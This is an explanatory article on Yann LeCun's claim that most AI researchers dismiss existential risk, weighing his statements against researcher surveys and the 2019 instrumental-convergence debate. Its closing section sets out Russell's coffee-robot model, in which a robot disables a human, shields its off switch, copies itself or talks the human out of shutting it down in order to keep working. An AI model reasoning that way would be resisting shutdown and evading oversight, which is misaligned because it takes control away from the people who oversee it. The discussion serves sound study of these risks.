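# Yann LeCun's claim that most AI researchers reject existential risk from AI

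## What did Yann LeCun say most AI researchers believe?

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist. Starting in 1988, he developed convolutional neural networks at Bell Labs, a design that let computers read handwriting and later recognise images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that underlies nearly all current AI. Journalists often call the three the "godfathers" of AI. LeCun has taught at New York University since 2003. He also worked at Facebook, later Meta, from December 2013 until late 2025 and became its chief AI scientist. Hinton, who supervised LeCun's postdoctoral year in Toronto, worked at Google until 2023. Bengio built a leading deep learning group at the University of Montreal. Stuart Russell, a professor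 at Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook and warned about advanced AI years before Hinton and Bengio did.

LeCun disagrees with the other three about existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. Much of the dispute concerns AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. LeCun has argued against these fears in public since 2015, and he has often added remarks about what other researchers think. Three claims tend to run together in what he says:

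The negligible-risk claim: AI is so unlikely to wipe out humanity that nobody should worry about it now.

The majority claim: most AI scientists and engineers do not believe in AI extinction scenarios.

The builders claim: the people who are afraid are rarely the people who build AI.

The negligible-risk claim is about machines, while the majority and builders claims are about people. A majority of experts can be wrong, so both claims about people could be true even if the risk is real. LeCun could also be right that the risk is negligible but wrong about what his colleagues believe.

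LeCun has never put the risk at zero. In a Quora question session, he wrote "I'm not saying that it's impossible", but added that people would have to be very stupid to let it happen. City AM reported his remarks in *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. In an early 2016 Facebook post, he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely to happen". Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced that post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*.

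### Researchers against outsiders, 2015 to 2017

The majority claim began as a contrast between AI researchers and famous people from other fields. In January 2015 Bill Gates joined Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in worrying publicly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), the journalist concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence creeping up on them. The journalist based this generalisation on the answers of four people: LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of Vicarious, an AI startup. LeCun himself made the more modest points that intelligence is separate from autonomy and that Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted".

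Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in the magazine's print edition that March, also reported that few people who worked in AI were particularly worried. LeCun stressed how hard human-level AI would be to build. Bengio, who agreed with him at the time, complained that the "fear-mongering" confused the public, might put off investors and students, and might even lead someone who believed it to attack researchers. Around the same time, LeCun told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that he would not say "never", but that some things were so far off that people could write science fiction about them without needing to worry yet.

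The majority claim was probably right about the field in early 2015. Some of the best support for it comes from people who did not share LeCun's calm. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wrote that few AI researchers were worried about AI safety when the year began. David McAllester, a machine learning professor in Chicago who thought an uncontrolled leap in machine intelligence would be dangerous, remarked that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. His remark suggests that much of the calm came from not expecting to see powerful AI. Popular Science's writer also identified time as the common thread in the replies. A consensus based on that expectation could weaken quickly if the technology arrived sooner than people thought.

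Concern about existential risk was also never limited to people outside AI research. Russell had already joined a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and he reported that senior people who had never voiced concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. LeCun later appealed to a silent group on the opposite side, and neither man said how many people he meant.

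The disagreement among researchers became public in December 2015, at a symposium during NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. LeCun and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, did not want to spend time on human-level AI because they thought it was so distant. Conn reported that many of the other participants disagreed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and argued for preparing early. Conn concluded that many researchers still were not worried, but that most now accepted that it was better to consider safety sooner rather than later. This is weak evidence about the whole field, because a symposium on the social impact of machine learning probably drew people who already cared about the subject. It does show that researchers could be unworried and still want safety research,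 which LeCun's claim about the majority leaves out.

Over the next two years, the press continued to draw the contrast, but in weaker terms. Introducing an interview with Bengio, MIT Technology Review reported that the direst warnings sounded overblown to "many" of the people developing the technology, a weaker claim than "most". LeCun talked mainly about timing. Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching...*, reported his view that human-level AI was still decades away and a robot takeover even less likely.

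### Spring 2023: the exceptions appear

By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had made the public familiar with large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. In March, an open letter whose signatories included Bengio and Russell called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. LeCun opposed the pause in a public conversation with Ng, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, where he supposed that the signatories had "several motivations". When CBS asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered that it was "not inconceivable". Digital Trends later reported this answer alongside LeCun's views. At the start of May, Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

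LeCun at first doubted that his two friends held the view people attributed to them. In April, in a Facebook discussion with the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he wrote that neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI was going to kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter and published a statement with it, saying that not even the leading experts could be certain that such tools would never be used in ways "catastrophic to society". Hinton, he added, had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would kill everyone, and had not said the chance was vanishingly small. LeCun answered that Bengio was worried about "catastrophic disruptions of the political, economic, and environmental systems". He doubted that Bengio feared a "Yuddite-style" hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority that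 happens too fast for anyone to react. "Yuddite" is a pun on Luddite and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for predicting that AI will kill everyone.

LeCun's reading of Bengio was defensible on that week's evidence. Bengio's statement was about catastrophe for society and did not mention extinction, and Aaronson himself acknowledged that many risks to civilisation fall short of extinction. But LeCun's answer also narrowed the question, because a person can reject a hard takeoff and still think that AI might cause a slower disaster from which humanity never recovers, which is also an existential risk. Hinton's words were vague enough to fit a very low probability or a fairly high one. The phrase "any significant probability" was no more precise, so LeCun and Aaronson could argue about Hinton's beliefs without naming a probability that would settle the matter.

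In early May LeCun restated his view of the whole field, calling it a "simple fact" that people terrified of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) "are rarely the people who actually build AI models". In another post he wrote that "almost everyone thinks making superhuman AI safe is eminently doable". He added that almost no one believed that doing so imperfectly would doom humanity, and that the remaining risk would be worth the benefits, as with driving or flying. This is a fuller version of the majority claim than anything from 2015. LeCun now attributes to researchers a confidence that they can make superhuman AI safe, and his claim no longer depends on such AI being far away. This is a different belief and needs its own evidence.

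By then, the builders claim had become harder to defend. Hinton and Bengio were exceptions to it, and neither was an outsider. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had written in February that it would "operate as if these risks are existential", although a company's statement is poor evidence of what its engineers think. The word "rarely" in the claim allowed for exceptions, but several of them were among the most prominent people in the field, and the 2015 contrast between scientists and celebrities no longer described the debate.

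Even so, LeCun's language hardened. Digital Trends reported that in June, at a Meta event in Paris, he told the BBC that the idea of an existential threat from AI was "preposterously ridiculous". TIME's profile *Yann LeCun*, from the same year, quotes the words "preposterous" and "apocalyptic cult".

### October 2023: the silent majority

LeCun made his most explicit claim about what most AI researchers believe in October 2023, in posts on Facebook and X. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, hosts an archive of the X posts. In one of them, he answered a writer who had complained that the public found AI risk too painful to think about. LeCun wrote that people in North America and the European Union were scared enough already, and he cited against the debate "the opinion of the *vast* majority of AI scientists and engineers (me included)". He gave no source for this claim about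 the majority. In another post that month, he gave his own opinion, calling the prophecies of doom "misguided and, in any case, highly premature".

Soon afterwards he called on the "heretofore silent majority of AI scientists and engineers" to speak up. He said they "do not believe in AI extinction scenarios" or believe that people have agency in making AI powerful, reliable and safe, and think that the best way to do so is through open-source AI. LeCun uses "open-source AI" to mean models whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify.

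On one natural reading of the "or", the majority includes a researcher who takes extinction quite seriously but thinks people can prevent it and prefers open models as the way to do so. A majority defined this loosely may well exist, but it would not be a majority that rejects extinction scenarios, which is how readers probably understood the post.

Bengio replied point by point on Facebook but did not dispute LeCun's claim about what most researchers believe. He said his concern was "prudence", not belief in any specific scenario. He wrote that nobody had given him a credible argument that powerful future AI would be safe if it did not share human aims, and that nobody yet knew how to design AI that did. He agreed that people have agency, but said the world was investing 50 to 100 times more in making AI capable than in making it safe. He said he had supported open source all his adult life,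 but that releasing much more powerful systems to everyone would be like handing out dangerous weapons. In the discussion that followed, which VentureBeat covered, LeCun answered that designing for safety was better than imagining catastrophes and that a good deal of money was already going into making AI safe and reliable. He rejected the weapons comparison, arguing that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm.

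Bengio's point about prudence applies even to researchers who don't believe any particular extinction story. Suppose a researcher thinks each story she has heard is more likely false than true, but puts the total chance of extinction at five percent. LeCun could count her as someone who doesn't "believe in" these stories, while Bengio would consider five percent ample reason to act. A majority of researchers like her would therefore not show that the profession thinks the danger is negligible.

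On 29 October LeCun replied to Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and head of the Future of Life Institute. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future controlled by a few companies*, he said that most academics supported open AI research and development, and he treated Hinton, Bengio and Russell as exceptions. He also told Tegmark that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists. DailyAI names the supposed lobbyists as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, while The Decoder lists Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI instead of Amodei. In April LeCun had denied that Hinton and Bengio held the alarming view at all, but by October he accepted that they were alarmed and described them as a small minority.

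Hinton and Bengio may not have been so isolated. In the same week, VentureBeat reported that they and 22 other AI academics and experts had proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. But 24 people are a tiny part of the profession, and people can want more money for safety without expecting extinction.

Tegmark had already pointed out that whether AI threatens human survival and whether companies should release their models openly are separate questions. LeCun acknowledged in a post that Tegmark had made this point, but he went on treating the two together because he thought fear of extinction could lead governments to restrict open models, leaving a few companies in control of AI. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called such concentration of power "a much bigger danger than everything else".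 This political argument is coherent and explains why he was so keen to mobilise his colleagues, but researchers' support for open research doesn't show what they believe about extinction. One scientist may want open models so that outsiders can inspect them for dangers, while another may think extinction talk absurd and still want to keep their company's models secret.

LeCun also made a concession that weakens the claim about builders. When Ng accused large technology companies of lying about the risks, LeCun declined to call it lying. "I think some of these tech leaders are genuinely worried about existential risk", he wrote, as VentureBeat reported, though he thought they were wrong and accused them of a superiority complex. If he was right that they were sincere, then some of the people in charge of building the most advanced AI feared existential risk.

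### Hinton's objection

LeCun thought the risk of AI takeover was minuscule. In November 2023, Hinton said this meant LeCun put great weight on his own opinion and hardly any on the opinions of many other equally qualified experts.

Anyone who starts with a very low estimate of the chance of catastrophe can keep it only by giving almost no weight to peers who disagree. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and two equally qualified colleagues put it at 1 in 10. Weighting the three equally gives (0.0001 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 6.7 percent. To stay below 1 in 1,000, the first expert would have to give his two colleagues a combined weight of less than one percent.

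LeCun replied that the assumptions behind those experts' fears were wrong. This is a legitimate answer, because averaging opinions makes sense when one has no idea why people disagree, and LeCun thought he knew exactly why.

But in that reply LeCun was judging arguments rather than counting opinions. If faulty assumptions justify setting aside Hinton and Bengio, then the silent majority's assumptions need examining too, and its size does not settle the question. The alarm of two of the field's founders should raise LeCun's estimate of the risk at least a little if numbers and credentials do count as evidence. He did not have to choose between these standards when arguing with Hinton, because he could argue the substance. The choice is harder to avoid for the legislators and newspaper readers to whom he addressed the majority claim, since they cannot check the assumptions and have little else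 to go on but the distribution of expert opinion. Later that month, in a post archived on Hugging Face, LeCun advised governments to listen to "people who know what they are talking about", though people who fit that description disagreed on this question.

### The job at Meta

Critics have offered a simpler explanation for LeCun's position, which is that he worked for Meta. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that worries about an existential threat were "complete B.S.", as Digital Watch reported in *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*. PC Gamer, in a headline, called this the attitude to expect from a company with "so much skin in the AI game". Meta did have an interest in the debate. It was giving away its Llama language models, and The Decoder suggested that it hoped to make them a common base for other companies' products, much as Google had done with Android on phones.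 Rules against open models would have damaged that plan. LeCun was already at Facebook when he made his 2015 remarks, so the consistency of his views doesn't rule out this explanation.

The Decoder nonetheless took him to be sincere, because a scientist of his standing could choose his employer and may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself. Later events have supported that judgement. Around the time he left Meta, LeCun was publicly saying that large language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and he remarked that many people at the company would have preferred him not to. He confirmed his departure in November 2025 and founded a new company, AMI Labs. In May 2026, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he still called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", partly because some high school students had become depressed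 after reading about them. Fortune (2026) reported the same interview mainly as an attack on warnings about lost jobs.

LeCun has kept this view since leaving Meta, so his job there does not explain it. He still has a commercial stake through AMI Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 and is developing an alternative to the language models he criticises. That stake gives him a reason to say that today's leading systems will fall short, but much less reason to say that most of his colleagues agree with him about extinction. LeCun himself told Axios that people should ignore the heads of AI companies because they "have a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. Anyone who accepts that argument against Altman or Amodei should also have applied it to LeCun when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, though it does not show that any of them is wrong.

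LeCun seems to have stopped claiming that most AI researchers reject existential risk. His plainest statements of the claim date from 2023, and no clear repetition since 2024 has been found, although he posts and talks so much that one could easily have been missed. In the Axios interview, he did not say what most researchers believe about extinction. He mentioned AI researchers as a group only to say that they have long been too optimistic about when machines will overtake humans.

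## Do surveys of AI researchers support him?

The answer depends on what "rejecting" existential risk means. A researcher might give it zero probability, think it unlikely, put it below some threshold such as 10 percent, or think it deserves no attention. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 40 percent. All five think it unlikely and three put it below 10 percent, so LeCun's claim is true of this group by either standard. But only one gives zero, and three give at least 5 percent. LeCun has compared the remaining danger from superhuman AI to that of driving or flying, and 5 percent is well above the risk of either.

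The five numbers also don't show who thinks the risk deserves attention. Even a small chance can be reason enough to act, as Bengio's point about prudence implies, so pollsters have to ask about that separately.

### The newest surveys

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 percent chose a slower one (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only weak evidence that opinion has changed. A researcher can also want a slowdown because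 of lost jobs or cyberattacks without expecting human extinction.

LeCun's best recent support comes from a University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent of answers. Malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent) each came up roughly three times as often. One respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about people using much less capable AI for their own benefit. Overall, 87 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

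In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answered her title's question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes further than the survey allows. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because it is already happening. The team also counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk, though some of these answers describe much the same fear. The three categories total at most 8.4 percent, which is still small. Existential risk was clearly not the chief worry of most respondents in 2024, but the question did not measure how many thought it negligible.

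O'Donovan and colleagues also found more concern among respondents who believed in powerful AI. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 5 percent of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of disbelievers. This fits the pattern of 2015, when much of the calm among researchers came from not expecting such machines soon. Other researchers have also shared LeCun's technical doubts. In an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent thought that scaling up the AI methods of the time was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Most of the UCL respondents wanted advanced models to be open-source, as LeCun had said of his silent majority, although the team did not define "open-source".

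### What researchers believed in 2023

The main source of researchers' probability estimates is a series of surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 the group was still promising the 2024 results. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which asked 241 language models the same question, still used the 2023 answers to represent human researchers. Those answers are now three years old, but they are well suited to testing LeCun's claim because AI Impacts collected them in October 2023, the same month he wrote about the silent majority.

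The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15 percent. Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

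| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

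If rejecting the risk means giving it zero probability, LeCun's claim is false among these respondents. At least 64 percent gave an extremely bad outcome some probability, and 58 percent gave it 5 percent or more. If rejecting the risk means thinking it unlikely, the claim easily holds, and 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. If it means giving the risk a probability below 10 percent, the result depends on how the question was worded. Most respondents gave a probability below 10 percent on three of the questions, but just under half did on the question about losing control.

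Grace and colleagues found that most respondents disagreed with LeCun about whether the problem deserves attention. Seventy percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. The survey also summarised Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want, and 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. And 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. LeCun could fairly have quoted that figure, though it is unclear whose concerns the respondents had in mind.

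The median researcher gave a similar answer in the earlier AI Impacts surveys, putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17 percent. Of those who answered this question, 48 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, a larger share than in 2023. From the 2022 survey to the 2023 survey, the date by which respondents thought high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, but the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent. So although the UCL survey links concern with belief in powerful AI, expecting it sooner did not make researchers as a group more pessimistic.

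Other surveys from those years support LeCun more. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues heard from 524 of the 2,652 machine learning researchers they approached, and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. Michael and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked specialists in natural language processing, the field that produced large language models, whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 64 percent disagreed and 36 percent agreed. Nuclear war need not kill everyone, so even fewer would probably have agreed if the question had been about extinction. But "plausibly" is vague, and someone who puts the chance at 3 percent could answer either way. Only 327 people out of a target population of 6,323, about 5 percent, took part.

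### The people who did not answer

Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. Suppose 15 percent of the people invited to a survey reply, and 45 percent of those give extinction at least a 10 percent chance. They make up 0.15 × 0.45, or about 7 percent, of everyone invited. Based on the replies alone, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 percent, if none of the people who didn't reply would have given such an answer, to about 92 percent, if all of them would have.

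Neither extreme is believable, but a modest difference between the people who replied and those who didn't could change the result. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. If only 48 percent of nonrespondents would have done the same, then most of the people invited would have put it below 5 percent.

Some researchers stayed away because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. A reader of Katja Grace's summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), also worried that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey.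 Another 492 people opened it and left without answering anything. If all of them would have given less than 5 percent, the share at or above 5 percent would drop from 58 percent to about 49 percent.

AI Impacts did more than most pollsters to find out how large this bias was. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents $50 and sent at least four reminders. Of those who started the survey, 95 percent finished, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women, industry researchers and highly cited researchers were underrepresented. Industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. That could matter for the builders claim, but in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that industry and academic respondents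 both had medians of at least 5 percent.

Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote it, so activists can't have produced the result. But this check can't detect the absence of people like Dietterich, who know the debate well and don't want to take part in it. Grace accepts that some bias always remains but thinks it is too small to matter much. That is probably true of the broad finding that a great many researchers take the risk seriously and few think it likely. It is harder to be sure that more than half of researchers would put the risk at 5 percent or more.

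The UCL survey is more exposed to self-selection. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that figure corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed replies from about 4.3 percent of those invited, in line with the 4 percent that AI Impacts gives. The UCL team offered no payment and assumes some self-selection. Both invitations described a general survey about AI, so people with strong feelings about extinction had no special reason to answer either one.

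### Wording and the choice of experts

In 2023, respondents who were asked about losing control of AI gave a median 10 percent chance that this would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, while those asked about AI causing such an outcome in any way gave 5 percent. The first probability cannot be higher than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many of these numbers are rough impressions that vivid wording can shift.

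Karger and colleagues (2023) found a much larger shift when they asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. Those who saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates almost a million times smaller than those who gave a percentage. If AI researchers responded the same way, the famous 5 percent would shrink to almost zero and LeCun would look much more typical. Grace doubts that they do. She argues that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5, and that many respondents gave 10 percent or more. She also knew of only one case in which the effect had appeared. It would be worth testing on AI researchers, since the dispute over the majority claim is partly about whether the small percentages they give reflect their real estimates.

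AI Impacts asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, which is close to existential risk as defined here but broader than the "extinction scenarios" in LeCun's post. Grace concedes that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on everyone dying. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, arguing that it treats researchers as if they could foresee the future and hides how uncertain they are. Both points give LeCun some support, but neither shows that researchers who fear permanent disempowerment reject existential risk.

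The surveys also differ in whom they count. The AI Impacts respondents had published at top venues, while UCL drew on a wider population that included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. In a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at a median of 3 percent, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a median of around 50 percent among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. LeCun spoke of "AI scientists and engineers", but surveys that recruit through published papers miss the many engineers who never publish.

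Expertise in AI is also different from expertise in its dangers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but it is equally possible that people who already worry are more likely to read them. Even if the first explanation is right, LeCun could be correct about what most researchers believe, but many of the researchers he counts would not have studied the question.

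### Signatures and impressions

People on both sides have also relied on signed statements, which are much weaker evidence than these surveys. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and other public figures signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. That October, LeCun signed an open letter organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which argued for openness in AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development and warns that AI could outrun people's ability to control it. The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic.

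None of these lists can establish what share of researchers holds a view, because nobody knows how many people saw each text or why the others didn't sign. The UCL team identified 165,226 people who had published AI papers over about four years. Even if all 1,171 employees were among them, they would make up only 0.7 percent, and the remaining 99.3 percent can't be assumed to disagree. The lists do refute claims that nobody of standing holds a view. *Pacing the Frontier* counts against the builders claim in particular, since its signatories work at the companies that build the most advanced AI. The Mozilla letter is even weaker evidence of views on extinction, because its subject is openness.

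Researchers' impressions of their colleagues are no better as measurements. Chris Manning, a Stanford professor who works on language processing, reported a "large, quiet majority", much as LeCun had described a silent one. Manning knows many researchers, so his impression deserves some weight. But people mostly talk to colleagues in their own circles, and someone known for a strong opinion may hear less disagreement than there is. A quiet majority is also especially hard to observe, since its members say little.

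Critics accused LeCun of misrepresenting the field. The survey results support them if he meant that the "vast majority" of researchers see no real danger, but not if he meant only that most don't expect AI to wipe out humanity. People who fear AI have exaggerated too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want, is a significant threat. Its evidence includes the 38 percent of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, but the other 62 percent gave them a lower chance.

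LeCun seems never to have cited a survey for the majority claim, although he could have. By October 2023, the results of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had been public for 14 months, and Michael and colleagues had published figures more favorable to his claim. It is not publicly known whether he ever answered such a survey. AI Impacts promised its respondents anonymity, so any answer he gave to its survey would not be identified as his.

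## Why does LeCun think the fears are mistaken, and how did Russell and Bengio answer?

LeCun dismisses the fears mainly because he thinks that machines will not seek power unless people build them to, and that machines able to take over the world are so far off that engineers will have time to make them safe. He made the first argument most fully in a September 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Russell and Bengio challenged that argument on Facebook the same month.

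### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and Zador argue in four steps:

1. Intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal, not the goal itself.
2. Humans link intelligence with dominance because of evolution. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals to dominate others and to reproduce.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.
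4. AI systems will therefore not try to dominate people of their own accord.

LeCun and Zador write that horns can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to, and that the same is true of intelligence. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males of both species do fight over access to females, so LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

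The animals are good evidence that an intelligent creature can lack any drive to dominate, but not that only evolution can produce one. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, objected that even if evolution leads to a survival instinct, a machine that never evolved won't necessarily lack one. In the essay's own example, male elephants fight because winning lets them mate, so dominance is a means to something else. A machine that can work out what helps it achieve its objective might also seek dominance.

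LeCun and Zador thought people would almost certainly use AI in weapons. They also worried about failures in life-critical systems, rising inequality and lost jobs, citing a prediction that AI might eventually displace 47 percent of US jobs. At worst, they wrote, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, though under human command. Such a war could itself be an existential catastrophe, so their argument, even if it succeeds, rules out only AI takeover.

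LeCun had already heard the main objection. In an early 2016 Facebook post, he wrote that taking over the world would require an AI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that he knew of nobody who feared malevolent AI. He said people feared instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help with its objective, and which could harm humanity incidentally. He quoted Russell's mathematical argument that if a system optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. For example, a robot built only to deliver coffee quickly would have no reason to slow down for a cat, because its objective doesn't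 include the cat's safety.

### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of the September 2019 exchange. A commenter, Elliot Olds, told LeCun that he had never seen him address instrumental goals directly. Olds wrote that an AI whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with that goal.

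Russell reduced the point to a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off first, but the robot has a button that disables the human. If the reward is 1 and the probability of being switched off is p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it disables the human. Disabling the human is therefore the better choice for any p above 0. Nobody has given the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power, and staying on is useful to it only because it has to be on to deliver the coffee.

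LeCun did not dispute the calculation, but replied that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them objectives with no safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he wrote, but nobody leaves out the brakes. In Russell's model, such a safeguard amounts to a penalty, c, for harming the human. Disabling the human is then worth 1 − c, which is less than 1 − p whenever c is greater than p. Since p can't exceed 1, any penalty above 1 protects the human whatever the value of p.

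Zador thought that attacking people would be a poor strategy anyway, because they would retaliate. If retaliation stops the robot with probability r, an attack is worth 1 − r even without a penalty, so the robot gains by attacking only when r is smaller than p. The threat of retaliation would deter a weak robot but not one strong enough to make r very small. Zador answered that an all-powerful robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

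The force field also exposes a gap in the penalty. Suppose p is 0.1 and the designers set c at 0.5:

| What the robot does | Expected reward | With p = 0.1 and c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human and the switch alone | 1 − p | 0.9 |
| Disables the human | 1 − c | 0.5 |
| Blocks the switch without hurting anyone | 1 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes violence the robot's worst option, but the robot still does better by blocking the switch than by leaving it alone. The designers can add a penalty for force fields, but the robot might then copy itself to another computer or talk the human out of pressing the switch. It still benefits from any way of preventing shutdown that the penalties omit. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute argued similarly in the debate that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it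 is safe enough.

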